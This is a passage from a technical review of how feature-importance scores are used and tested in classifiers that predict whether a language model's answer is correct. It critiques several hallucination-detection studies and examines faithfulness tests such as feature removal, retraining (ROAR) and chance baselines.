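Pedapati and colleagues tested four language models (Llama-2-13B, Flan-ul2, Mistral-7B and GPT-4) on four question sets. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test recall, while SQuAD and CoQA supply a passage that contains the answer. The researchers also tested two older models, Pegasus and BART, on summarizing news articles. They trained each classifier on 1,000 labelled answers and tested it on the remaining thousands. An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3.

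The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.88 on Llama's answers to TriviaQA, compared with 0.79 for the best single score, the model's average stated confidence. The gain was 0.14 for Mistral on SQuAD but 0.02 for GPT-4 on TriviaQA. On BART's summaries, the classifier scored 0.57, slightly below the best single score. The gains persisted when the competing scores could use as many queries to the language model as the classifier. But the classifier learned from 1,000 labelled answers and the competing scores had none, so some of the gain may come from the labels rather than the new features.

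To find out which features mattered, Pedapati and colleagues ranked them by absolute weight and listed up to four for each classifier, leaving out weights of 0.0001 or less. The two highest-ranked features for each set of questions were these:

| Dataset | Llama-2-13B | Flan-ul2 | Mistral-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | resampling similarity; resampling meaning count | resampling similarity; resampling meaning count | resampling similarity; paraphrasing similarity | resampling similarity; resampling meaning count |
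| SQuAD | reordering similarity; repetition meaning count | reordering similarity; no second feature | reordering similarity; repetition meaning count | reordering similarity; repetition meaning count |
| CoQA | resampling similarity; repetition meaning count | resampling similarity; repetition meaning count | resampling similarity; resampling meaning count | resampling similarity; repetition meaning count |
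| Natural Questions | paraphrasing similarity; resampling meaning count | stopword-removal meaning count; resampling similarity | paraphrasing similarity; resampling meaning count | paraphrasing similarity; resampling meaning count |

Pedapati and colleagues concluded that different language models have the same important features on a given dataset. The top-ranked features support this, since all four models have the same top feature out of ten on three of the four datasets, which is very unlikely to be chance. On the fourth, Natural Questions, paraphrasing similarity ranks first for three models but fourth for Flan-ul2, whose top feature is the meaning count after stopword removal. The paper still counts paraphrasing and resampling as important for all the models on this dataset. That is true if ranking in the top four is enough, but four features drawn at random from the ten would include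 at least one from each method about 40% of the time.

The results for summaries fit the conclusion less well. For BART, the top four features are the same, and in the same order, on both news datasets. But on one of them, XSum, BART and Pegasus share none of their top four features. BART's list is weak evidence, though, because it describes classifiers that barely beat guessing.

A more basic problem is that the ranking may depend on the features' units. Pedapati and colleagues do not say that they standardised the features before ranking them. If they did not, the ranking favours similarity because it runs from 0 to 1, while a meaning count for five answers runs from 1 to 5. The raw weights in the previous section's invented classifier favoured similarity for the same reason. A similarity feature does come first in 19 of the 20 lists.

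The labels may also be biased towards similarity. Pedapati and colleagues used ROUGE both to measure the similarity between answers and to decide which answers were correct, so errors in the labels may be correlated with the similarity feature, a bias that Santilli and colleagues describe. When Pedapati and colleagues marked the summaries with GPT-4 instead, the AUROCs were broadly similar, but this check did not cover the question-answering data.

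Comparisons between two similarity features are safer because both use the same scale. On SQuAD, similarity after reordering ranks first for all four models, and Pedapati and colleagues take this to mean that sensitivity to passage order indicates whether an answer is right. Their Flan-ul2 result on SQuAD gives this some support, because the feature's weight there matches a real statistical link with correctness. Reordering similarity is the only feature with a weight above 0.0001 in that model. A logistic regression with one feature ranks answers exactly as that feature does, so reordering similarity must have an AUROC of about 0.80 by itself, compared with 0.70 for ordinary similarity between resampled answers.

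But a feature's name can be misleading. Reordering similarity is also among the top four features for every model on Natural Questions, where each question is a single search query. A single sentence can't be reordered, so on this dataset the feature is presumably just another measure of how similar resampled answers are. Its weight there isn't evidence that the models are sensitive to sentence order.

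### What transfer between language models shows

If different language models share their important features, a classifier trained on one model's answers should work on another's. Pedapati and colleagues found that this largely held. The classifier trained on Llama's TriviaQA answers reached an AUROC of 0.94 on Flan-ul2's answers and 0.80 on Mistral's, each about 0.01 below the classifier trained for that model. Across all 48 transfers between models on the question-answering datasets, AUROC fell by 0.04 or less in 45 and never by more than 0.08. The researchers suggest that one classifier might serve many language models on a given dataset. They did not test transfer between datasets, which they expected to be harder, partly because only some datasets supply passages.

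A classifier built for one model can be useful for another even when the two models' classifiers rank different features as most important. On XSum, the BART and Pegasus classifiers share none of their top four features, yet BART's classifier scores 0.71 on Pegasus's summaries, against 0.73 for Pegasus's own.

A classifier that puts most of its weight on resampling will rank most answers much like one that puts most of its weight on stopword removal, because the features overlap. If a language model is sure of an answer, the answer tends to stay the same under resampling, paraphrasing and the removal of stopwords such as "the". If the model is unsure, the similarity features tend to fall together. Transfer shows that agreement in general is linked to correctness for both language models, but not which agreement feature either classifier needs. The weights don't show this either, because a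 near-copy of an important feature may have a weight of almost zero.

Nor does a good AUROC show that the transferred probabilities are well calibrated, so an explanation of the stated probability may not carry over.

### A top feature with an AUROC of 0.28

In *BEACON* (June 2026), the feature with the highest importance had an AUROC of 0.28 when used alone. The paper concludes that interactions among its 31 features are essential. A simpler explanation is that this feature is predictive by itself, since reversing its ranking gives an AUROC of 0.72.

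The experiment used one language model, Mistral-7B, on questions from seven datasets. For each question the system generated about 30 responses, including 25 random samples, one answer reached through written reasoning, and one answer to a paraphrase of the question. An answer counted as correct if its sentence embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, had a similarity of at least 0.85 to that of a reference answer. Only 15 of the 31 features can be computed from text, and the rest need token probabilities or other internal values, although the abstract describes the method as text-only.

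The ranking uses split gain in XGBoost, expressed as a share of the total:

| Rank | Feature | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cluster entropy | 11.6% |
| 2 | Semantic entropy, 20 answers | 11.5% |
| 3 | Semantic entropy, fewer answers | 7.1% |
| 4 | Highest uncertainty on a sub-question | 5.2% |
| 5 | Mean disagreement between answers | 4.1% |
| 6 | Mean similarity between answers | 3.7% |

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread more evenly over different meanings. Cluster entropy seems to be a related measure, though the paper does not define it precisely.

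BEACON labels wrong answers 1 and correct answers 0, and it computes a single feature's AUROC from the raw values, without fitting anything. The AUROC is therefore the chance that a wrong answer has a higher value than a correct one. The designers expected wrong answers to have higher entropy, but cluster entropy has an AUROC of 0.2806. In about 72% of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer had the higher cluster entropy, so reversing the ranking gives an AUROC of 0.72. The paper also reports average precision, which is consistent with this result. Cluster entropy's average precision is 0.52, below the about 0.61 expected from random scores when 61% of the answers are wrong.

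With its sign reversed, cluster entropy is by far the best single feature the paper tested. The next best, semantic entropy, has an AUROC of 0.595. The full classifier averages 0.812, and its lead over the best single feature shrinks from the reported 0.22 to about 0.09. Cluster entropy's high gain is therefore unsurprising, because a tree can use either high or low values of a feature to predict that an answer is probably correct, whichever direction the designers expected.

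Interactions between features may still matter, but this comparison does not show that they do. One test would be to compare the boosted trees with a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. BEACON compares them with a neural network and other tree ensembles, all of which can use interactions. The paper's text also assigns semantic entropy the 11.6% share that its table assigns to cluster entropy, so one feature's share appears next to another's AUROC.

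The flipped result, in which more scattered answers are more often correct, might come from coding the feature in reverse or from differences between datasets. The share of wrong answers ranges from 27% on yes/no questions to 85% on questions that require several facts, and according to the paper, Mistral gives consistent wrong answers to unanswerable questions. If answers scatter more on the datasets where Mistral is usually right, the pooled ranking can reverse even if more scattered answers are less often correct within each dataset. Single-feature results for each dataset would show whether this happened.

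Some evidence suggests that pooling datasets also helps the classifier. When BEACON trained and tested a separate classifier on each dataset, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, always below the pooled figure. This may be because telling easy datasets from hard ones can raise the AUROC only when the test includes several datasets. But each of these classifiers also had much less training data, which could also explain the drop.

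Mean disagreement equals 1 minus mean similarity, so the features in fifth and sixth place carry the same information. Together they account for 7.8%, which would put them third. Semantic entropy over 20 answers may also outrank the version over five partly because gain tends to favour features with more possible split points. Five answers can be divided into groups in only seven size patterns, whereas 20 answers allow hundreds.

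The paper's most informative check compares smaller feature sets. One version of the classifier had an AUROC of 0.789 with all 31 features and 0.780 with only four features and five calls to the language model. A ten-feature version did slightly worse than the four-feature one, at 0.766, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise. According to the paper, the four features include the main sources of gain and have a combined share of about 30%. The other 27 features therefore account for most of the gain, yet removing them barely lowers the AUROC. This is possible because gain measures how much the splits on a feature improved the model's fit during training, not how much accuracy would be lost without that feature. The small drop in AUROC is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the remaining features are "essential, not redundant".

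BEACON reports classification results for Mistral-7B only, although its title includes the word "cross-model". In a preliminary comparison, the average values of seven features differed more than threefold between Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that applies Mistral's thresholds to Llama's answers could therefore misclassify them, even if the same features were informative for both models.

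### Importance as support for a hypothesis

BEACON compares its ranking with other results, but other studies often use the importance scores themselves as confirmation. One example is CHECK, a clinical system described in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025). It is based on the idea that true statements produce stable predictions and false ones produce scattered predictions. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B answer 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials, then had the same model judge the answers against a database of trial summaries.

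The features come from running each finished answer through five language models: three Llama models, Nemotron-70B and a DeepSeek model. At every token, each model assigned probabilities to the possible next tokens. Some features describe one model's uncertainty, such as the entropy of these probabilities. Others measure how much two models' probabilities differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The classifier combined a random forest, a logistic regression and boosted trees, and reached an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out answers.

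Entropy features and features measuring divergence between models both ranked high, and Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues say this validates their hypothesis. They do not name the importance method they used, which matters for a combined classifier because weights, split gain and permutation could each rank the features differently. They also match each group of features to a kind of error. High entropy is supposed to indicate that a model lacks the knowledge to answer, and divergence between models is supposed to indicate that a model assigns high confidence to a false answer. But the labels only separate true from false answers, so a ranking based on them can't show that each group detects its own kind of error.

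The ranking may also reflect how the training data was produced. The examples came from answers that Llama wrote with either a full summary of the trial or only its title. With the summary, 97% of its answers were factual and 0.3% were false. With only the title, 38% were factual and 31% were false, and the judge could not settle most of the rest. As a result, about 99% of the false examples came from the title-only condition, and about 72% of the true ones came from the summary condition. A classifier given only the condition for each answer would have an AUROC of about 0.85. Entropy and divergence may be important partly because they indicate how much information Llama had.

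The difference between summaries and titles can't fully explain the classifier's performance. In a second test, where that difference does not arise, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 without retraining. The test used paragraphs about diseases, which GPT-4o had written in true and deliberately falsified versions. But deliberately falsified text may differ from the mistakes a model makes unprompted, and the AUROC fell to 0.76 when the researchers split the paragraphs into single claims. The importance ranking comes from the clinical-trial classifier, so the second test supports the features as a group but not their order of importance.

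*Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Bhatt, 2026) describes a detector based on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain works by minimising prediction errors. The study used 200 examples, half of them correct, from a benchmark of questions with supplied passages. One feature, uptake, measures how much the passage changes the probability of the answer. The description of the experiment does not name the language model that supplied the probabilities. Other features measure whether the verdict on a claim stays the same when the claim is paraphrased, whether paraphrased claims contradict the answer, and how far several explanations of the same claim overlap in wording.

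Bhatt then added three features, including entity-focused uptake, which ranked first across models. According to Bhatt, this validates the hypothesis that fabrication concentrates in names, numbers and technical terms. The formula does not allow that conclusion:

entity-focused uptake = uptake × (1 + 2 × entities/tokens).

The formula multiplies a single uptake value for the whole answer by a factor that grows with the share of names and numbers. It does not measure whether those words in particular depend on the passage. An answer with a fabricated date and well-supported verbs gets the same value as one with a supported date and fabricated verbs if their overall uptake and share of names and numbers are equal. The feature's high rank could come from ordinary uptake, the density of names and numbers, or the combination.

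When Bhatt added the three new features, the random forest's AUROC rose from 0.827 to 0.867, and the other classifiers also improved. Bhatt added all three at once, so the comparison doesn't show whether entity-focused uptake produced the gain. The sample is also small, with 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. At that size, an AUROC near 0.83 has a standard error of about 0.03, although comparing two classifiers on the same examples is somewhat more precise than that figure suggests.

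The paper also reports that the overlap between explanations did not separate true answers from false ones. Bhatt interprets this to mean that language models explain false claims as coherently as true ones. That may be right, but the feature counts shared words, so two explanations that make the same argument in different words would look inconsistent.

### Direction without size, and size without direction

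Two studies that examine the language model's internals use SHAP. One reports the direction of its features' effects on the prediction, and the other reports the size of its features' effects. Neither result is enough to support the conclusions drawn from it.

*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called CCPS, which takes the last internal state before the model produces each token and pushes it, in five steps of increasing size, in the direction that most quickly makes the chosen token less likely. The idea is that a confident choice should resist the push. The method turns the results into 75 features per token and feeds them into a small neural network. The features cover the original probabilities, the probabilities after each push, and how far the state had to move before a different token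 became the most likely.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested four language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on exam-style questions. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.83. A KernelSHAP analysis associated high original entropy with lower confidence. It associated higher confidence with a large gap between the two leading tokens after a push to the model's internal state, and with needing a large push to change the answer. The researchers conclude that the response to the push provides critical information beyond the initial state.

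Their plots, however, show the correlation between each feature's values and its SHAP values. In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value on the logit scale is w(x − μ), where w is the feature's weight and μ is its mean. This is a straight line in x, so the correlation is exactly +1 for any positive weight and −1 for any negative one. Weights of 3 and 0.003 give the same bar, although the first moves the score a thousand times as far for the same change in the feature. In a neural network, a weaker correlation may simply mean that the effect is curved or depends on other features. The plots are a reasonable check that the classifier uses the features in the expected direction, but they don't rank the features by influence and can't show whether the pushes add anything to the original probabilities. Comparing the classifier with one trained on the original probabilities alone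 would test that directly.

In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) studied true-or-false claims. They used the language model's output vocabulary to translate the internal state at each layer into a leaning towards "True" or "False", and treated these leanings as arguments in a debate, each with a strength between −1 and 1. Five features summarised the debate: the average and variance of the strengths before neighbouring arguments influence each other, the same two measures afterwards, and the number of conflicts between neighbours. They computed each feature for the lower, middle and upper layers, which gave 15 inputs for boosted trees.

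The wider study covers two Llama models and Mistral-7B. The detection results appear to be for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, since the same figures appear in a later comparison that names a model of that size. The variance of the initial strengths, especially in the middle layers, had the highest importance under interventional SHAP. Chen, Yin and Toni conclude that strong disagreement in the middle layers is associated with a higher risk of error.

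The AUROCs of the individual features are a partial check on the SHAP ranking. The variance of the initial strengths also has the highest average AUROC of these features, at 0.77 over six datasets, compared with 0.82 for the full classifier. It equals the full classifier on TriviaQA, at 0.91, but scores only 0.54 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The feature that SHAP ranks first is therefore linked to correctness on most of the datasets, but not all.

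It is less certain that variance between layers reflects disagreement. Variance can be high because some layers point strongly to "True" and others strongly to "False". It can also be high because some layers point strongly to one answer and others to neither, which isn't really disagreement. An importance total measures how far a feature moves the prediction, not whether high values raise or lower the risk. The feature that counts conflicts directly has an average AUROC of only 0.58.

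The result also depends on how the internal states are translated. When Chen, Yin and Toni used a translation tuned to match the model's final predictions, the debate's verdict agreed with the model's own answer 93% of the time instead of 87%, but the average AUROC for detecting errors on three datasets fell from 0.87 to 0.67. "Variance in the middle layers" is therefore a property of the model's internal states under one particular translation. Chen, Yin and Toni describe their method as diagnostic rather than as a definitive explanation of the model's reasoning.

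### What recurs and what does not

In five of the six studies, some measure of spread or uncertainty ranks near the top, whether across answers, possible next tokens, language models or layers. The exception is Bhatt's detector, whose top feature mainly measures dependence on the supplied passage. Because the studies use different classifiers and importance methods, the pattern is unlikely to come from a flaw in any one classifier or method.

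Still, the pattern partly reflects which features the classifiers were given, because an importance score only compares a feature with others in the same classifier. All ten features that Pedapati and colleagues used for question answering measure variation between answers, so a variation feature was bound to rank first. Their analysis couldn't have shown that the subject of the question mattered more, because subject wasn't among the features.

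The same limitation explains an apparent disagreement about token probabilities. They rank among the leading features in CHECK, but in *BEACON* the highest-ranked feature that depends on them is twelfth. CHECK had no repeated answers, whereas BEACON had about 30 responses per question and several overlapping measures of how much they varied. Token probabilities may carry similar information in both cases but rank lower in BEACON because more of the other features overlap with them.

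Features based on written reasoning do poorly in the two studies that used them prominently. Bhatt found no useful signal in the overlap between explanations. BEACON describes the match between a direct answer and a reasoned answer as a strong sign of error, but that feature is not among the 15 it ranks as most important. Two studies are too few to dismiss such features, especially as both measured similarity fairly crudely.

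The exact ranking of features varies. In Pedapati and colleagues' results, it changes with the dataset and, in a few cases, with the language model. The direction of a feature's effect can also differ. High entropy lowers confidence in CCPS, while high cluster entropy is associated with correct answers in BEACON's pooled data. These studies give developers reason to include measures of spread, but not to expect that a particular measure will rank first, or even have the expected sign, on new data. Another reason for caution is that none of the language models named in the six studies is newer than early 2025.

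## How can the faithfulness of an importance score be tested?

Testing an importance score requires turning it into a prediction and checking that prediction against the classifier. As a working definition, a score is faithful if it predicts how much the classifier's output changes after a stated change to a feature, and if the changed input is one the classifier can meaningfully handle.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call these two conditions agreement and validity. For agreement, the explanation implies some change Δ̂ before anyone alters the input, and running the model on the altered input gives the actual change Δ. The explanation passes if

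|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a tolerance. Validity requires that training prepared the model for inputs of the altered kind. Their own language model learned by filling in masked words, so replacing a word with the mask gives it a familiar sort of input. A developer could prepare a reliability classifier in a similar way by blanking out features at random during training.

Whether an importance score passes a faithfulness test can depend on the output scale and the tolerance, as the invented classifier with logit = −1 + 3a − 0.5s shows. For the answer with similarity a = 0.4 and s = 4 distinct meanings, similarity contributes −0.9 to the logit, and resetting it to its mean of 0.7 raises the logit by exactly 0.9. On the probability scale, the SHAP value of similarity is −0.18, but the same reset raises the probability by only 0.15, from 0.14 to 0.29. The SHAP value therefore passes with a tolerance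 of 0.05 and fails with one of 0.02. It is still correct, and differs from the effect of the reset because it averages over two orders of adding the features, while the reset corresponds to only one.

An importance score can correctly predict what happens when a variable changes even if the variable's name misleads the reader about what it represents. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an internal variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The "reordering similarity" that Pedapati and colleagues computed for single-sentence questions probably has the same problem.

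### Removing a feature without refitting

In the removal test that needs the least computation, the tester replaces a feature with a neutral value, usually its mean, and runs the same classifier again. To test a whole ranking, the tester removes features in order of claimed importance and records how fast the output or accuracy changes. If the ranking is good, the output or accuracy should fall steeply at the start. The main advantage is that this tests the same classifier that the explanation describes.

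For a logistic regression, the test is nearly circular because contributions measured from the mean on the logit scale pass by arithmetic. A failure would suggest a software error or a baseline other than the mean. For other classifiers, the test can fail for more interesting reasons, but it can also mislead.

One reason is that either of two features can be enough to produce the same output. For example, suppose a decision tree outputs 0.2 if the similarity is below 0.5 or there are more than three meanings, and 0.8 otherwise. The answer with a = 0.4 and s = 4 meets both conditions. Resetting either feature to its mean leaves the output at 0.2, so a tester who removes one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters. Resetting both raises the output to 0.8. SHAP values measured from the average answer give each feature −0.3, which is a reasonable way to divide the 0.6 difference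 but wrongly predicts the effect of removing either feature alone.

Unfamiliar inputs cause a second problem. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured its size in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using a network that recognised objects in 76.68% of ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects had therefore survived, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

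Tables of features have the same problem on a smaller scale. Hooker and Mentch generated data in which the outcome depended on one feature plus a little noise, while a second feature had a correlation of 0.9 with the first but no effect of its own. Random forests learned roughly the right pattern where there was training data. Where one feature was high and the other low, there was no training data, and the forests' predictions depended on both features. Shuffling the irrelevant feature creates many rows like this, so the feature appears important. Neural networks trained on such data disagreed widely with each other on these combinations.

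In such a case, the importance score correctly describes the fitted function, because the forest does respond to the second feature in the corners. However, the score lacks validity because real inputs never fall in those corners.

### Removing a feature and refitting

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute importance scores for every example in the training and test sets, replace the highest-scoring inputs with an uninformative constant, and train a new model from scratch on the altered data. They repeat the training five times because results vary slightly between runs. If the scores picked out the informative inputs, the new models should be much less accurate. On three sets of photographs, the basic explanation methods they tested did no better than a random choice of pixels. Retraining is the slow step for image networks, but a reliability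 classifier with a few dozen features can usually be retrained quickly.

The weakness of ROAR is that the refitted model is not the one that the explanation described. The paper's own check on artificial data shows why this matters, although Hooker and colleagues draw a different lesson from it. They generated sixteen features, of which only four carried the signal:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with label y = 1 if z > 0.

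Here z is the signal, η is noise shared by the features, ε is further noise, and the vector a is zero except in its first four entries. Hooker and colleagues then ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed those features without refitting the model, but with refitting it held until all twelve were gone. They conclude that only the test with refitting exposes the bad ranking.

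The formula suggests that both tests gave correct results, but about different things. The twelve features contain no information about z, but they do contain information about the shared noise η, so a fitted linear model will generally give them weight to subtract that noise from the other four. Deleting them therefore worsens that model's predictions. A new model can predict well without them, because the other four features are enough to separate the signal from the noise.

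Hooker and colleagues also give a warning that matters for classifiers with an ℓ1 penalty. If the penalty has dropped one of two nearly identical features, a classifier refitted without the one it kept will use the dropped one instead, making the kept feature look useless. They advise hiding the dropped features before refitting.

For linear regression, Hooker and Mentch worked out how far overlap lowers the result. Deleting a feature with weight w and refitting raises the squared error per row by approximately

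w² × (variance of the part of the feature that the others cannot predict).

If the feature has a correlation of 0.9 with one other feature and none with the rest, the other features leave 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of its variance unexplained. Its measured importance is about a fifth of what it would be for an independent feature with the same weight. They saw a similar effect in real data on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it without refitting a random forest, but low when they refitted after shuffling, probably because features such as the season carry much of the same information. They advise removing suspect features in pairs as well as one at a time, because the joint effect can't be worked out from single-feature scores.

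A ranking can even do well under ROAR without describing the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with an example in which the inputs are two fair coin tosses and the label is the result of the first. Suppose half the models rely on the first toss and half on the second. A faithful explanation identifies the toss each model uses, so for half the models the tester deletes the second toss and the label stays perfectly predictable. If an explanation always names the first toss, the tester always deletes that toss and the label becomes unpredictable. This explanation gets the better ROAR score although it contains no information about the model.

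In image experiments, Song and colleagues blurred the importance maps, which cannot add information about the network. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring doesn't apply to an ordinary table of features, but the coin example has a counterpart there. A fixed list of features with answer agreement at the top could score well for every reliability classifier trained on a dataset, including one that relied on the type of question.

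### A faithful score for a dispensable feature

The two removal tests give different results for the invented classifier when one feature is copied. Suppose the classifier receives similarity twice and gives each copy a weight of 1.5. For the answer with a similarity of 0.4, each copy contributes −0.45.

| What the tester does | Change in the answer's logit |
|---|---|
| Resets one copy to the mean, 0.7 | +0.45 |
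| Resets both copies to the mean | +0.90 |
| Deletes one copy and refits | 0 |

The score of −0.45 exactly predicts the result of resetting one copy, so it is faithful to the fitted classifier. But the classifier doesn't need both copies. If a developer removes one and refits the classifier, the other takes a weight of 3 and every prediction stays the same, or changes slightly if training penalizes squared weights. The result after refitting is useful for deciding which features are worth computing, but explaining how this classifier arrived at a probability of 0.14 requires the result without refitting.

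Resetting only one of the two copies still violates validity. A row in which similarity is 0.7 and its exact copy is 0.4 can never occur, so no training example determined how the classifier should treat it. Resetting both copies together gives a possible row, so the group's total of −0.9 meets both validity and agreement, whereas the single scores meet only agreement.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and chance

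Researchers who study explanations of text classifiers often report two removal scores that ERASER, a 2020 benchmark, made standard. Comprehensiveness measures how much the classifier's output changes when the inputs highlighted in the explanation are removed. Sufficiency measures how close the output stays to the original when only those inputs remain.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite results. For the decision tree that outputs 0.2 when either condition holds, an explanation that names only similarity is fully sufficient, because similarity alone keeps the output at 0.2. But its comprehensiveness is zero, because the number of meanings keeps the output at 0.2 when similarity is removed. Together, these results correctly suggest that the explanation gives one adequate reason and omits another. Neither test checks how the explanation divides credit among the features it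 names.

Raw scores of this kind are hard to interpret, since removing almost anything from an input tends to change the output. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each explanation with random selections of the same size. Their example is the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. The empty input scores 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the two words retain

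(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

of the signal. They then try 50 random selections. In the example the explanation beats 46 of them, a win rate of 92%. By their own formula, which counts the four failures and adds one to both parts of the fraction, the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10. One such input is thus weak evidence, and they average over hundreds.

The result also depends on how the tester removes the other words. If the tester replaces them with words from other reviews, the same explanation retains 39% of the signal and its win rate falls to 68%. Basu and Chakraborty tested both deletion and replacement on seven language models and four English datasets. For one Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate of attention-based explanations fell from 86% with deletion to 43% with replacement. Switching the method moved 5 of 28 such comparisons across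 their threshold for positive evidence. With deletion, nearly a third of the explanations they tested, mostly those based on gradients, did worse than chance.

In a direct comparison on explanations of step-by-step reasoning, the win rate and ERASER's score disagreed on comprehensiveness 53 times. In 49 of those cases, ERASER's score counted as positive and the win rate did not. One explanation had a comprehensiveness of 0.96 but a win rate of 36%. Removing the steps it named changed the output a great deal, but removing random steps usually changed it more.

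This comparison is easy to apply to reliability classifiers. Ten features form only 45 pairs, so a tester can try every pair instead of sampling. But beating chance is easy, since a list that names the same generally useful features for every answer would usually do so. A fairer test of a local explanation would compare it with the classifier's global ranking.

### Planting an effect of known size

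Removal tests provide no known correct answer against which to check an importance score. Planting a known effect does, but only if the tester plants it in the classifier and not just in the data. In Hooker and Mentch's two-feature simulation, the second feature had no effect on the outcome, but the random forests had learned to use it in corners of the feature space that contained no data. An importance score above zero for that feature therefore does not prove that the explanation method misrepresented the forest.

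A tester can avoid this by adding a known term to a trained classifier. Suppose the term lowers the logit by 1 for every answer of more than 200 words, and 30% of answers are that long. The term averages −0.3, so it contributes −0.7 to a long answer and +0.3 to a short one. Interventional SHAP values for length should shift by exactly those amounts, whatever the rest of the classifier does, because the SHAP values of a sum are the sum of each term's SHAP values. A different shift would indicate sampling error, a mistake in the code or the use of another version of SHAP. Conditional SHAP, for example, would assign some of the −0.7 to features correlated with length.

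Planting an effect tests only whether a method recovers that kind of effect. For example, a method could measure a separate penalty for length perfectly and still handle an interaction between length and similarity badly.

### Predicting the output on changed inputs

A more demanding test checks whether an explanation helps someone foresee what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used it on the explanations that language models write for their own answers. A model judged a record, such as a patient's profile, and explained its judgement. Five other language models then predicted its judgement of a slightly different record, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

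gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%, because a quarter of the errors are removed. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of records, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Despite these average gains, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new judgement wrong after reading them.

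Most of the work in designing a test is choosing the changed inputs. Mayne and colleagues warn that changing one thing at a time misses interactions, random edits produce incoherent cases, and large changes test the predictor's general knowledge. They used real records that differed from the original in at most two features, which also partly meets the validity condition.

The explanations in that study were sentences, but the same test works for importance scores. A tester would show people the features, the output and the scores, and ask them to predict the classifier's output for a similar answer. The decision tree with two sufficient conditions shows how this test differs from checking the calculation. The tree's SHAP values of −0.3 and −0.3 are correct, but a reader would naturally expect resetting one feature to raise the output from 0.2 to 0.5, when it actually stays at 0.2.

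A good result also depends on the person using the explanation to predict the classifier's output. An explanation that is vague about the classifier may still help by reminding people of something true about the task. People may also fail to benefit from a precise explanation because they cannot do the arithmetic.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a limit on methods that, like SHAP, are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting value, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

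A small example conveys the reason. Two classifiers use only similarity, which takes four equally common values:

| Similarity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of classifier A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Output of classifier B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Classifiers A and B both have an average output of 0.5. For an answer with a similarity of 0.4, both output 0.3, so the SHAP value is −0.2 for each. Raising the similarity to 0.6 increases A's output by 0.2 and decreases B's by 0.2. Even an exactly computed SHAP value therefore doesn't show whether raising the similarity would raise or lower the output.

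This limit does not apply to linear models, because each feature has the same weight at every value. In the invented logistic regression, a contribution of −0.9 at a distance of −0.3 from the mean implies a weight of 3, which determines how any change in similarity affects the logit. The limit does apply to tree ensembles and neural networks, since both can produce the outputs of either A or B, although a developer can rule out B by forcing the output to rise with similarity.

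A different theorem concerns retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" here means that the ranking puts every feature above or below every other.) The proof needs only one condition, that training can produce equally good models that rank two features in opposite orders. A ranking that follows each model has to flip, and a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. Reporting a tie avoids the error but leaves the ranking incomplete. (Caraker and colleagues describe the earlier theorems as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong, since SHAP has both.)

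How much correlation between features affects their importance scores depends on the type of classifier. In Caraker and colleagues' simplified model of boosted trees, if two features have correlation ρ, the one that the first tree splits on gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other. At a correlation of 0.9, it gets more than five times the importance, even though it is no better a predictor. A linear model with an ℓ1 penalty can give all the weight to one of the two features, while a large random forest divides the importance almost evenly between them. Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

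A logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has a single best fit for a given dataset, so retraining it with a new random seed doesn't change the model. A new sample of questions can still reverse the ranking of two features that are close in importance. This instability doesn't make the scores for one fixed classifier wrong. Caraker and colleagues address it by averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models, which yields stable scores with ties between interchangeable features. The averaged scores describe the training procedure more than the particular classifier in use.

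### When methods disagree

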